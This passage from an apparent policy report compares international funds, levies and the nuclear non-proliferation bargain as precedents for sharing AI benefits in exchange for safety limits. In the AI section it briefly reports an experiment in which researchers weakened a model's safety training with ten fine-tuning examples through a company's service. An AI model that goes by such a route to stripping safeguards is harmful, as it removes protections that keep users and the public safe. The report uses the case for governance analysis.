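Negotiators had reasons for leaving these gaps. Easy access to seeds is one of the treaty's main benefits, and a heavier charge might have discouraged breeders from using them. Switzer and colleagues also cite scholars who think governments might never have agreed on a treaty that covered every crop. By 2023 governments were considering a subscription, under which companies would pay every year for access whether or not they had anything to sell. A subscription would bring in money sooner, but companies could still get seeds elsewhere, and public research institutes might struggle to pay.

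Donors gave more to a related body with a clearer job. The Global Crop Diversity Trust pays for gene banks, which store seeds and other plant material. By the end of 2022 it had received more than $253 million, mostly from governments, which was about eight times as much as the Benefit-sharing Fund had received. It invests the money and spends only the returns. Donors can see fairly precisely what they are paying for, since the Trust estimates that $725 will keep one crop variety in an international collection forever. Even so, the Trust had less than a third of its $850 million target.

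### Genetic data that anyone can download

Companies increasingly work with genetic sequences and may not need a physical sample. They can download the sequence of a plant or microbe from a public database without signing a contract or paying the country it came from. At a 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that large companies that benefit from this data should contribute to a new fund.

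The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Its suggested rate is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, for companies above a certain size in sectors such as medicines, cosmetics, plant breeding and biotechnology. At least half of the money is supposed to go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

A drug company with revenue of $2 billion and profits of $300 million, for example, would owe $2 million on the revenue measure or $3 million on the profit measure, and could easily afford either. If these industries paid in full, the fund could raise hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and supporters spoke of $1 billion. But the decision says only that companies "should" contribute, and for months after the fund opened none did. The first contribution, later in 2025, was $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a small start-up.

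The Cali Fund bases its suggested rates on a company's size and industry, which anyone can check in its accounts. This avoids having to trace a finished drug back to every sequence that researchers used, which would be close to impossible. But a company that hardly uses the data may object to paying as much as one that depends on it. A national government could still make the payments compulsory for its own companies, though those companies would complain about foreign competitors that paid nothing.

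### The levy on air tickets

France has shown that a levy for international health can work. In July 2006 it added a charge to tickets for flights leaving its airports. Economy passengers paid €1 for a flight within Europe and €4 for a longer one, while business and first class passengers paid €10 and €40 respectively for the same flights. The charge raised roughly €160 million to €210 million in most years before the COVID-19 pandemic.

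Much of this money went to Unitaid, an agency that France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and the United Kingdom launched in 2006 to make medicines and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper and easier to get. It helped create a market for children's HIV drugs, which manufacturers had neglected because few children in rich countries needed them. It also founded the Medicines Patent Pool.

The charge on airline tickets was easy to collect because airlines already counted their passengers and paid other taxes on them. An economy passenger could avoid it by driving to an airport in a neighbouring country, but hardly anyone would do that to save €4. The charge was a fixed amount, so lower fares did not reduce the income from each ticket. Total income still depended on how many people flew, and French airports lost about 70% of their passengers in 2020.

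However, only about ten countries introduced such a levy. Some governments worried that it would put off tourists, and others, such as the United Kingdom, preferred to give from their ordinary aid budgets. The levy gave Unitaid a steady income, but because so few countries adopted it, France has provided more than half of Unitaid's money.

### What makes a levy collectable?

Levies raise money when payers have a legal duty to pay, when the collector can see the event that triggers the charge, and when payers cannot get the same thing free elsewhere. The French ticket charge met all three conditions. The Digital Solidarity Fund could see the contracts but had no power to make buyers include the charge. The Cali Fund cannot compel payment either, and nor could any levy on AI companies unless governments made it law.

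The duty to pay can come from a contract instead of a tax law. Companies have mostly paid the levy for using the World Health Organization's flu-surveillance network. Vaccine makers need current virus samples, which are hard to get quickly from anyone else. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the small number of companies and the modest sum may also have helped. The plant treaty also uses contracts, but seed companies can get seeds from many other places. This suggests that a contract can be enough if the collector controls something the payer needs.

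Removing the free alternative can do harm, though. The Cali Fund could raise money more easily if databases charged for genetic sequences, but scientists everywhere, including in poor countries, benefit from free access. Governments have so far chosen to keep the data open, and open access may well be worth more than the money they could raise by ending it.

The Adaptation Fund met all the conditions and still lost most of its levy income, because its credits became almost worthless. The carbon market set up under the 2015 Paris Agreement takes a larger share for adaptation, 5% of credits. But governments can also trade emission cuts directly with each other under the agreement, and contributions from those trades are encouraged, not required. If the compulsory charge becomes a burden, some trade may move to these direct deals.

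A tax law also doesn't guarantee that the money will keep going to the fund. When France raised its ticket charge in 2020, it used the extra money for its own transport projects. It raised the charge much further in 2025, to €7.40 for an economy flight within Europe, mainly to reduce its budget deficit.

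## Has sharing nuclear technology bought restraint?

Sharing civilian nuclear technology is the closest precedent for a safety bargain over AI. Since the 1950s, countries with nuclear expertise have offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that agree not to build weapons. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, whereas President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. But it is hard to tell how much of this restraint resulted from sharing the technology, and some scholars think sharing made countries more likely to build weapons.

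### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

The United States at first tried to keep its nuclear knowledge secret. In 1946 it also proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the world's uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to keep America ahead. Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union and Britain from testing their own bombs by the end of 1952.

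In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach. Governments would give some of their uranium to a new agency, which would pass it on to countries that wanted it for electricity, medicine and farming. The United States began training foreign scientists and supplying small research reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957. According to *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012), governments created the Agency to improve security by giving countries less reason to seek nuclear weapons. It promotes peaceful uses, and its inspectors check that nobody is diverting material from civilian plants. The Agency ended up supplying very little uranium, because most countries preferred to deal directly with the United States or the Soviet Union.

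The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments agreed in 1968, turned this approach into a bargain. A country that joins without nuclear weapons promises never to acquire them and lets the Agency inspect all its nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises its right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help it develop that technology promise to do so. All members, including the five the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes the arrangement as a system of rewards for countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

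The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the obligations of countries without nuclear weapons much more precisely than what they were promised in return. Inspectors can check whether a country has diverted plutonium, but the treaty sets no amount of funding for peaceful technology and no date for disarmament. Unlike the ozone treaty, it has never had its own fund, yet almost every country has joined it. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

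Some historians therefore doubt that the rewards mattered much. A review of new scholarship in H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons for working together to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and that the familiar story of a bargain is too simple. Both could pressure their allies and offer them military protection. West Germany and Japan, for example, had the industry to build weapons but also had American troops on their soil. Many other members could not have built a bomb even if they had wanted to, so they gave up almost nothing by joining. The long list of members is therefore weak evidence that the benefits passed the fifth test, bringing states into an agreement.

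### What the Agency's members receive

The Agency's regular budget comes from assessed contributions and pays for inspections and most of its staff. Contributions to its Technical Cooperation Fund, which pays for help to developing countries, are voluntary. Members agree on a target for the fund, which was around €90 million a year in the early 2020s, and the Agency uses the UN's scale of assessments to suggest each member's share. A country with 2% of the scale would be asked for €1.8 million. Members can legally refuse, but most pay, and the fund usually collects around nine tenths of its target. Recipients also pay 5% of the cost of their national projects. Developing countries still complain that assistance, unlike inspections, has no guaranteed funding.

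Donors can give extra money for projects they like. In a 2018 speech posted on New Paradigms Forum, an American official said the United States had given more than $374 million this way since 2010.

The money mostly buys training, expert visits and equipment. *Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation*, a US government fact sheet, says the programme covers more than 50 areas, including health, agriculture, water and nuclear power. In the 1990s, for example, the Agency helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease. Workers bred male flies, sterilised them with radiation and released them from aircraft until the wild population died out.

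The fund was never large enough to pay for nuclear electricity. A big reactor can cost more than $5 billion, which is roughly what the fund collects in 50 years. Countries that want reactors buy them from foreign companies, often with loans from the seller's government.

The fund also gives the Agency little to bargain with. The Agency's founding statute is 11 years older than the treaty and forbids political conditions on assistance, so a country can belong to the Agency and receive help without joining the treaty. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 2009 audit for the US Congress, listed payments to countries outside the treaty and to countries without full inspection agreements in force. Politics still affects who gets help. Countries that disagree with the United States on policy tend to receive more after they make large concessions on nuclear weapons and while they sit on the Agency's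 board. The increase after concessions looks like a reward for restraint, but the increase for board members suggests that other governments also use aid to win votes.

Helping countries and policing them can conflict. Roberts notes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the Agency has never settled whether assistance, inspection or safety should come first, and that this sometimes slows the adoption of better inspection methods. Separating the jobs would avoid the conflict, but inspectors might then find it harder to gain access, because governments tend to be more welcoming to an organisation that also trains their cancer doctors.

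### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and ran with American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and called the test a peaceful explosion. Other governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear exports.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that India was part of a general pattern. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme or build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann's explanation is that civilian help makes a weapons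 programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, so leaders find it more tempting in a crisis. A later book, *Atomic Assistance*, follows several cases in detail, including American help to Iran before its 1979 revolution and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq, according to the Rising Powers Initiative.

Earlier studies looked at agreements between governments and left out the Agency's own technical cooperation. Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied that cooperation in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*. They found that countries were more likely to start a weapons programme if they had received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. If they are right, some of the help meant to reward restraint made it less likely. But the finding doesn't apply to most of what the fund does, such as treating cancer or controlling insects.

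Both findings face a selection problem. A government that is already thinking about a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first. Suppose that 10 out of 100 countries secretly want the option of building a bomb. They sign six nuclear agreements each, the other 90 sign two each, and three of the 10 later start weapons programmes. A researcher would find that 30% of the countries with many agreements started programmes and none of the others did, even if the agreements made no difference. Controlling for wealth and military threats helps, but nobody can directly measure what a government secretly wants.

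In *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), four scholars replied to Fuhrmann. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found in separate work that countries were more likely to get nuclear weapons if they received especially sensitive help, such as bomb designs or equipment for enriching uranium. If this kind of help causes most of the spread of nuclear weapons, suppliers could safely share much other nuclear technology.

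Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, questioned whether agreements are the right thing to count. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Miller counted reactors instead, using yearly data on each country from 1954 to 2000, and looked at how often a country began a weapons programme the following year.

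| Country's situation that year | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Implied number of programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than other countries to start a weapons programme. Countries with a reactor either working or under construction were more than twice as likely as the rest to start one, but this result depends on only four programmes. One was Iran's, which began while war had stopped work on its reactor. Without Iran, the rate for this group would fall from 0.51% to about 0.38%.

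Miller then used regression to control for other differences between countries. In seven of nine versions, nuclear energy was associated with a lower chance of starting a weapons programme, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. In a version that controlled for wealth and industry, countries with a reactor operating or under construction had about 40% higher odds of starting a programme. Countries with an industrial base had more than seven times the odds of those without one.

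The figures for finishing a bomb are just as fragile. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight that had none. Miller puts North Korea in the second group because foreigners had barely begun to build its only two real power reactors. Moving it to the first group raises the success rate for countries with a programme from 44% to 50% and lowers the rate for those without from 37.5% to about 29%. With so few cases, Miller's data cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction, as Miller partly acknowledges. They do count against the idea that selling a country a power station usually leads it to build a bomb.

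Miller and Fuhrmann may both be right, because they measure different things. A supplier cannot take back the knowledge scientists gain from a training course, but a power reactor needs fuel and parts for decades. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country that tried to build a bomb could therefore lose its electricity supply as well as its reputation. Reactors also attract foreign spies and inspectors. Iraq, Israel, North Korea and Syria all hid important nuclear work, and none of them had a nuclear power industry for foreigners to watch.

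Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation can weaken a developing country's ability to build a bomb. In Yugoslavia, contact with foreign laboratories gave talented scientists other options, including careers abroad. This account is plausible for Yugoslavia, where the programme was badly run, but it is probably a poor guide to India, where foreign training helped build a large and loyal nuclear establishment.

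Suppliers have only sometimes used their leverage over the countries that depend on them. In the 1970s, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to buy plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and the United States blocked the sales or secured stricter safeguards. In 1978 it began requiring countries that bought its nuclear exports to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. So for more than twenty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, a country could often buy nuclear equipment without accepting such inspections.

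### The reactors promised to North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but kept its reactors secret from the Agency until 1992. The Agency then concluded that North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. After a crisis that came close to war, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, which worked much like a fund to buy one country's restraint.

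North Korea agreed to shut down its working reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium, stop building two larger reactors, and let inspectors watch the sites. In return it would get two modern power reactors, of a type less suited to making plutonium for bombs, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, it would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The two governments would also move towards normal relations.

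The United States, South Korea and Japan set up an organisation to deliver the reactors and the oil. South Korea promised to pay about 70% of the reactors' roughly $4.6 billion cost, and Japan promised $1 billion. The United States paid for much of the oil, but Congress had not voted on the agreement and was reluctant to fund it, so deliveries were often late. Disputes over contracts and money also delayed the reactors. Builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, a few months before the target completion date.

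By then American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was buying equipment to enrich uranium, which would give it another way to make a bomb. American officials raised this in Pyongyang in October 2002 and said afterwards that North Korean officials had admitted it. North Korea denied making any such admission. The oil shipments stopped in December, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

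Some people blame North Korea for the collapse, arguing that it took the oil while preparing to cheat. It had promised in a 1992 declaration with South Korea not to enrich uranium, and it repeated its commitment to that declaration in the 1994 agreement. Pakistan's president later wrote that the scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with centrifuges for enriching uranium, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting Americans a modern enrichment plant.

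Others blame the United States. The reactors were years behind schedule, most sanctions stayed in place until 2000, and the two countries never normalized relations. In January 2002 President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". American officials later said they were less sure how far the enrichment work had progressed by 2002. On this account, North Korea kept the part of the agreement that mattered most, and began looking for an alternative when it became clear that the United States might not deliver.

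North Korea probably breached its promises, and the United States probably gave it less reason to keep them than the negotiators had intended. But the plutonium freeze held for eight years. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021), a study of how to reverse weapons programmes, counts even small steps away from a bomb as a reversal, and by that standard the agreement worked for a while. North Korea also never finished the two reactors that could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The oil and the abandoned building work cost about $2 billion, which seems cheap for that result.

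The agreement's biggest exchange was to come last. North Korea had to allow full inspections before it received the reactors' key parts, so it would have had to reveal its past work before it knew whether the reactors would ever run. The United States had to keep paying for years before it knew what North Korea had hidden. The Multilateral Fund's instalments involved smaller risks, since a country that missed a target would lose one payment and a donor could lose only what it had already paid.

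### Fuel without the enrichment plant

Most power reactors run on uranium of which 3% to 5% is the type that splits easily. Bombs usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can make both, so a country that says it wants to produce its own reactor fuel worries its neighbours. The country may have an honest reason, since a supplier could cut off its fuel in a political dispute.

The Agency's low-enriched uranium bank is meant to remove that reason. It holds about 90 tonnes of uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large reactor. If politics interrupts a country's normal supply, the country can buy from the bank at the market price, provided it accepts full inspections and has no unresolved problems with them. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million, with money from the investor Warren Buffett, if governments gave another $100 million. The United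 States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway did so, and the uranium arrived in 2019.

This request was unusually well designed. Donors knew what they were buying and needed to pay only once, because a country that takes uranium pays for its replacement. The bank did well on the first two tests. No country is known to have used it, but that is weak evidence about whether it has worked, because insurance can be worth having even if nobody makes a claim. Most countries with reactors already trust the market to supply fuel. The countries most determined to enrich uranium, such as Iran, have wanted more than a backup supply, and a stock that fills one reactor would not reassure a country with ten.

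The bank also doesn't require countries to give up enrichment. Some developing countries had suspected that it would, and saw the idea as a way to keep them dependent. The United States has asked for more in its own agreements. The United Arab Emirates promised in 2009 not to make nuclear fuel, and Taiwan later accepted similar terms, as Cleary describes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. Supporters called this the "gold standard", but American diplomats soon became uneasy with the phrase, partly because few other countries would agree to the terms. The Emirates had no enrichment plant to give up and wanted reactors quickly. A country that already has the sensitive technology is much harder to persuade.

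### How much of this applies to AI?

Writers on AI policy often borrow from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found that most don't propose copying nuclear institutions exactly. Many use those institutions to identify mistakes or to show that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously. A difference between the technologies can therefore be useful, because it may explain why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI.

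The best parallel is between nuclear material and advanced chips. Both are physical, expensive and hard to make. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an AI agency that would both share benefits and check compliance, and points out that chips have even fewer suppliers than nuclear goods. Each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making AI chips can be done by only one to three companies. A country that depends on those companies has something to lose, as does a country with imported reactors. But chips don't give off radiation, so a hidden stock would be harder for inspectors to detect, and chips are already being smuggled. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October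 2024 and May 2025.

The parallel with nuclear technology no longer holds once someone has trained a model. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file that anyone who has it can copy. A supplier can stop sending uranium, but it cannot recall a file from thousands of computers. Safety training is also easy to undo. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They did this through a company's online service, so keeping the weights private does not solve the problem if customers can retrain the model, although the company can at least close the customer's account.

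Gomes concludes that restricting access may push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised models, where nobody can see what they are doing. Miller similarly argues that countries without nuclear power are harder to monitor. Gomes's conclusion is a good argument for offering supervised access, but a weaker one for releasing a model's weights, because people can also run a released model unobserved.

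AI has many more uses than a bomb. A country can give up nuclear weapons without losing nuclear electricity or anything its farmers or hospitals need. Limits on frontier AI may make it worry about its whole economy as well as its army, so it would probably want more in return for accepting them. Governments also controlled nuclear technology from the start and could promise to share it, whereas private companies own most frontier AI.

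Finally, governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. After Hiroshima, nobody needed to argue that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, but several of the works Hatz reviews point out that there is no such agreement about AI. A government that thinks the risk is exaggerated will see limits as a burden with no benefit, and may suspect that the countries proposing them want to stay ahead, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. In one of those works, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The offer of peaceful technology then helped bring in other countries, but it could not have created the superpowers' shared interest.

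## Which features separate the funds that worked from those that stalled?

The nuclear bargain rested on an interest the superpowers already shared. Other funds may also owe much of their success or failure to circumstances their designers could not change, so anyone who wants to copy a successful fund has to work out how much of its success came from its design.

Velasco and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, tried to do this in February 2026 with AI in mind. The nine funds they studied include Gavi, the Global Fund, the Green Climate Fund, the Global Environment Facility, the Adaptation Fund and the UN Technology Bank. The other three are the Global Infrastructure Facility, which helps prepare projects that private investors might pay for, the Global Financing Facility, which supports the health of women and children, and an $8.5 billion package for South Africa's move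 to cleaner energy. They did not include the Multilateral Fund.

### Five factors and two ways to fail

The team used a "most-different systems" design, which compares cases that have as little in common as possible. Suppose a vaccine fund, a road fund and a forest fund all succeed, and independent experts review proposals at all three. Because the funds differ in almost every other way, the reviews may well be part of the reason they succeeded. The comparison also has to include funds that failed, because if one of them had the same kind of reviews, the reviews alone cannot have been enough for success.

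Velasco and colleagues found five factors that seemed to recur in the more effective funds. Donors, recipients, civil society and technical experts share authority over decisions. Recipient countries set their own priorities. Funding is predictable because it comes from several sources and donors commit it for several years. The funds measure their results and revise how they measure them as they learn. They also have safeguards against fraud and conflicts of interest.

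The study also describes two ways funds fail. Companies that profit from a fund can gain too much influence over it, and a fund that depends on a few donors may have to change its priorities when those donors change theirs.

The idea deserves better evidence than the study gives for either failure. Its example of company influence is that more than 80% of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine went to rich countries through direct deals in the first year. But rich governments could have made those deals regardless of who sat on Gavi's board. Its example of dependence on a few donors is that 50 donors provided 92% of the money in one Global Fund round, but 50 is not a small number of donors. The American pledge of $6 billion, roughly two fifths of that round, is a better example.

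A more basic problem with the method is that the team drew its factors partly from the nine funds and then tested them on the same nine. A theory built to fit nine cases will usually fit them. The study also has no single standard of success. It cites the money Gavi raised, the number of projects the Adaptation Fund approved, and a 73% fall in AIDS deaths in countries the Global Fund supports. The study presents its findings as hypotheses.

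### Ratings that don't fit

The study's annexes rate each of the nine funds on 21 qualities, usually in a few words. For balanced decision-making, the Global Fund's entry is "Donor dominance" and the UN Technology Bank's is "Balanced representation". If shared governance led to success, we would expect the Bank to have done better than the Global Fund. But the annexes list $55.4 billion for the Global Fund since 2002 and only about $40 million a year for the Bank. Even the $40 million looks far too high, since Turkey promised the Bank only $2 million a year and few large donors joined in.

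Other verdicts in the annexes contradict the study's main text. The main text uses Gavi's board as its first example of shared authority, but the annexes report "power imbalances with donor influence" there. The main text also praises the Global Environment Facility's voting rule for preventing domination, but the annexes report donor influence over the Facility's strategy.

Local ownership doesn't separate the funds well either. According to the annexes, both the Technology Bank and the Green Climate Fund do work that suits local needs. The Bank still raised little money, and the Green Climate Fund was still slow.

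Predictable money, measured outcomes and safeguards fit the ratings better. Gavi and the Global Fund do well on all three, and the Technology Bank does badly. However, these features may be a result of success rather than its cause, because a fund with billions of dollars can afford auditors and statisticians, and its donors will insist on them. The Global Fund tightened its financial checks after its theft scandal, when it had already spent about $13 billion. Those checks may have helped it keep its donors, but they can't explain how it attracted them.

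With 21 qualities and only nine funds, a quality could match the pattern of success and failure by luck. Suppose we tossed a coin to decide whether each fund had each quality. The chance that a given quality would match the outcome in at least eight funds is 10 in 512, or about 2%. But the chance that at least one of the 21 would do so is about 34%.

### Equal boards, unequal results

The Multilateral Fund and the Green Climate Fund both have equal seats, so that can't explain why the Multilateral Fund has done so much better. Their voting rules differ slightly. A smaller share of the board can block a proposal at the Green Climate Fund, where any five of the 24 members are enough. If all 14 members of the Multilateral Fund's committee vote, blocking a proposal takes five of them, or four from the same group. But the Environmental Investigation Agency points out that votes are very rare at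 any of these funds. Most of a typical project's wait at the Green Climate Fund also has little to do with the board.

Developing countries have most of the 16 seats on the Adaptation Fund's board, and donors have given it far less than they have given the Green Climate Fund. This gap is only weak evidence that donors are less generous to funds they don't control, because governments had expected a levy on carbon credits to provide much of the Adaptation Fund's money.

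Seats may be a poor measure of control. *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (Graham and Serdaru, 2020) argues that rich countries can control a fund through its funding rules instead of its votes. At climate funds attached to development banks, votes depend partly on how much each country contributes. At climate funds in the UN system, where governments expect equal votes, rich countries have pushed for rules that let donors decide what their own contributions fund. The Multilateral Fund limits this by letting a donor spend at most 20% of its contribution on its own projects. Gavi's recent experience supports the argument. The United States influenced Gavi's choice of vaccines by withholding money, which it could have done under any voting rule.

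### Six rival explanations

Six other features might explain why some funds did better than others. A feature isn't necessary if a fund succeeded without it, and it isn't enough if a fund had it and still struggled.

| Feature | Case for | Case against | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, measurable goal | Gavi's donors could count vaccinated children | COVAX had a precise target and delivered less than half of it on time | Mostly the designers |
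| Binding obligation | The Multilateral Fund helped countries meet treaty deadlines | Gavi delivered vaccines without a treaty | Governments, if they can agree |
| Donors' self-interest | Rich countries that paid the Multilateral Fund were protecting their own people too | Rich countries' wish for early doses led them to outbid COVAX | Mostly the problem |
| Agreed unit of cost | The Multilateral Fund compared projects by cost per kilogram | The International Atomic Energy Agency helps with medicine, farming and power without one | Partly the problem |
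| Secure revenue | Donors paid over 92% of what they had agreed to give the Multilateral Fund by 2003 | The Green Climate Fund has $12.1 billion in cash and still pays slowly | Designers and donors |
| Available, affordable technology | Manufacturers could supply Gavi with existing vaccines | Computers were on sale everywhere, but the Digital Solidarity Fund raised very little | Mostly the problem |

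A narrow goal probably helps most with raising money, because donors can see what their money will buy. It doesn't guarantee that the goods will arrive. A goal can also be precise without being worth much, like the UN's goal of getting the Technology Bank working by 2017.

An agreed unit of cost becomes useful later, when staff have to choose between projects. The Atomic Energy Agency may manage without one because most of its projects are small, so a poor choice wastes little money. The Green Climate Fund funds much larger projects and has to argue about each one.

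Secure revenue does little for a fund that can't spend the money it already has. It matters more to a fund with programmes already running. In 2025, for example, the Global Fund had to cut grants that were under way.

It is harder to judge whether donors' self-interest helps a fund. It can bring in money, but the United States left the Green Climate Fund even though people in rich countries also suffer from climate change. Donors may also want a project more than the recipients do. Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney (2011), in *Principles or Principals?*, note that this has sometimes happened at the Global Environment Facility, which donor governments designed. A ministry that accepts a project mainly because donors are paying may not maintain it for long. Under the ozone treaty, recipients faced deadlines and could lose trade, so they had their own reasons to want the projects finished.

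Every fund that clearly succeeded had a technology it could buy, which is nearly true by definition because technology funds exist to spread something that somebody can already make. It is more useful to ask whether manufacturers can make more of it when the money arrives, as they could with childhood vaccines but not with COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021. Affordability is partly a result of funds' large orders, which can bring prices down.

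Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and past technology funds cover only a few of those combinations. The Multilateral Fund had all six, so we can't tell from its success which ones it needed. The Vienna fund for science and technology lacked most of them, so it is hard to tell which absences, if any, contributed to its failure.

### Did the successful funds have easier problems?

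Political scientists have argued for decades about how much the success of environmental treaties depends on their design. In *Institutions for Environmental Aid*, Keohane and Levy (1996) brought together studies of the ozone treaty's fund, the Global Environment Facility, the clean-up of the Rhine, and deals that cancelled countries' debts in return for protecting nature. They found some evidence that aid made governments care more about a problem, helped them reach and keep agreements, and made them better able to act. But conflicts of interest often got in the way, and the successes depended on dedicated leaders and on interests that happened to align.

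Compatible interests describe the ozone case well. Leadership is a less satisfying explanation, because people tend to notice it after a success. The Vienna fund's supporters visited one government after another to ask for money, and none agreed. If any had, those supporters might be regarded as great leaders.

Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that the nature of a problem affects both how well an agreement works and which kind of agreement governments choose. Governments may ban something when there are affordable alternatives, and otherwise only try to slow its growth. Someone who compared the ozone treaty with a weaker agreement might therefore conclude that bans work, even though cheap substitutes had made both the ban and its success possible.

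Similarly, having fewer people to police made the ozone treaty easier to enforce and influenced the enforcement rules that governments wrote. Only a limited number of factories made ozone-damaging chemicals, whereas millions of people could trade illegally in endangered species.

If Mitchell is right, comparing very different funds is a poor way to measure the effect of design, because the problems they address differ along with their designs. The Oxford team could reply that it was looking for features that might carry over to a new field, and that a study of vaccine funds alone might find only what works for vaccines. That is a fair defence of using the method to get ideas, but it doesn't show that any of the five factors caused a fund to succeed.

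Larger datasets help a little. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two. One splits 14 international arrangements, most of them environmental, into 37 usable cases, and the other splits 23 arrangements into 92 cases. Both include the ozone treaty. Experts judged how far each arrangement had changed what governments did or eased the problem.

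In the smaller dataset, the chance of a significant or major improvement in behaviour was 95% when countries understood a problem fairly well, their interests didn't clash badly, and they had strong institutions and leadership to deal with it. The chance was about 11% when all three conditions were reversed. With only 37 cases, the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is very large. Clashing interests were much more damaging when countries also didn't understand the problem well.

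Some of the results give little support to the Multilateral Fund's design. In the larger dataset, the average correlation between legally binding rules and compliance was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between binding rules and progress on the problem was −0.27. In the smaller dataset, incentives aimed at individual members had a correlation of 0.13 with changes in behaviour and 0.02 with solving the problem.

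These weak correlations don't show that deadlines and payments had no effect in the ozone case. Governments may choose binding rules for harder problems, which would make the rules look less effective than they are. The correlations also provide little evidence about treaties that combine deadlines, payments and a trade ban. But they are a good reason not to assume that a binding treaty with payments will work for other problems.

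Arrangements that improved members' knowledge of the problem did better in both datasets. Improved knowledge had a correlation of 0.59 with changes in behaviour in the smaller dataset and 0.28 with compliance in the larger one. It may not have caused the better results, since countries that cooperate well may learn more from each other. Still, designers can choose to pay for research and measurement, as the ozone treaty's members did with their expert panels.

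The two datasets point in opposite directions on whether it helps when the countries pushing for action are stronger than the reluctant ones. In the smaller dataset, this advantage had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in behaviour. In the larger one, its correlation with compliance was −0.17. Since the effect of having the strongest countries on your side is unclear even with dozens of cases, nine funds are unlikely to be enough to determine the best way to design a board.

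### Funds with similar problems

Mitchell recommends comparing agreements that deal with nearly the same problem, such as the eight that manage tuna fishing on the high seas. There are fewer similar technology funds, but a few pairs are useful to compare.

One comparison is between Gavi and the Children's Vaccine Initiative, which it replaced. Gavi had money from the Gates Foundation and a board that could make decisions, and its record was much better. The need for vaccines had hardly changed, so this is fairly good evidence that Gavi's organisation and funding mattered, though it doesn't show which mattered more.

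The comparison between Gavi and COVAX suggests that a good organisation can struggle badly when the problem changes. COVAX had design faults of its own, but it also had Gavi's years of experience in buying vaccines.

The plant treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund has raised far less than the Global Crop Diversity Trust, which also pays for conserving crops. Donor control is unlikely to be the main reason, because the treaty's governing body and the Trust's donors each nominate four members of the Trust's board.

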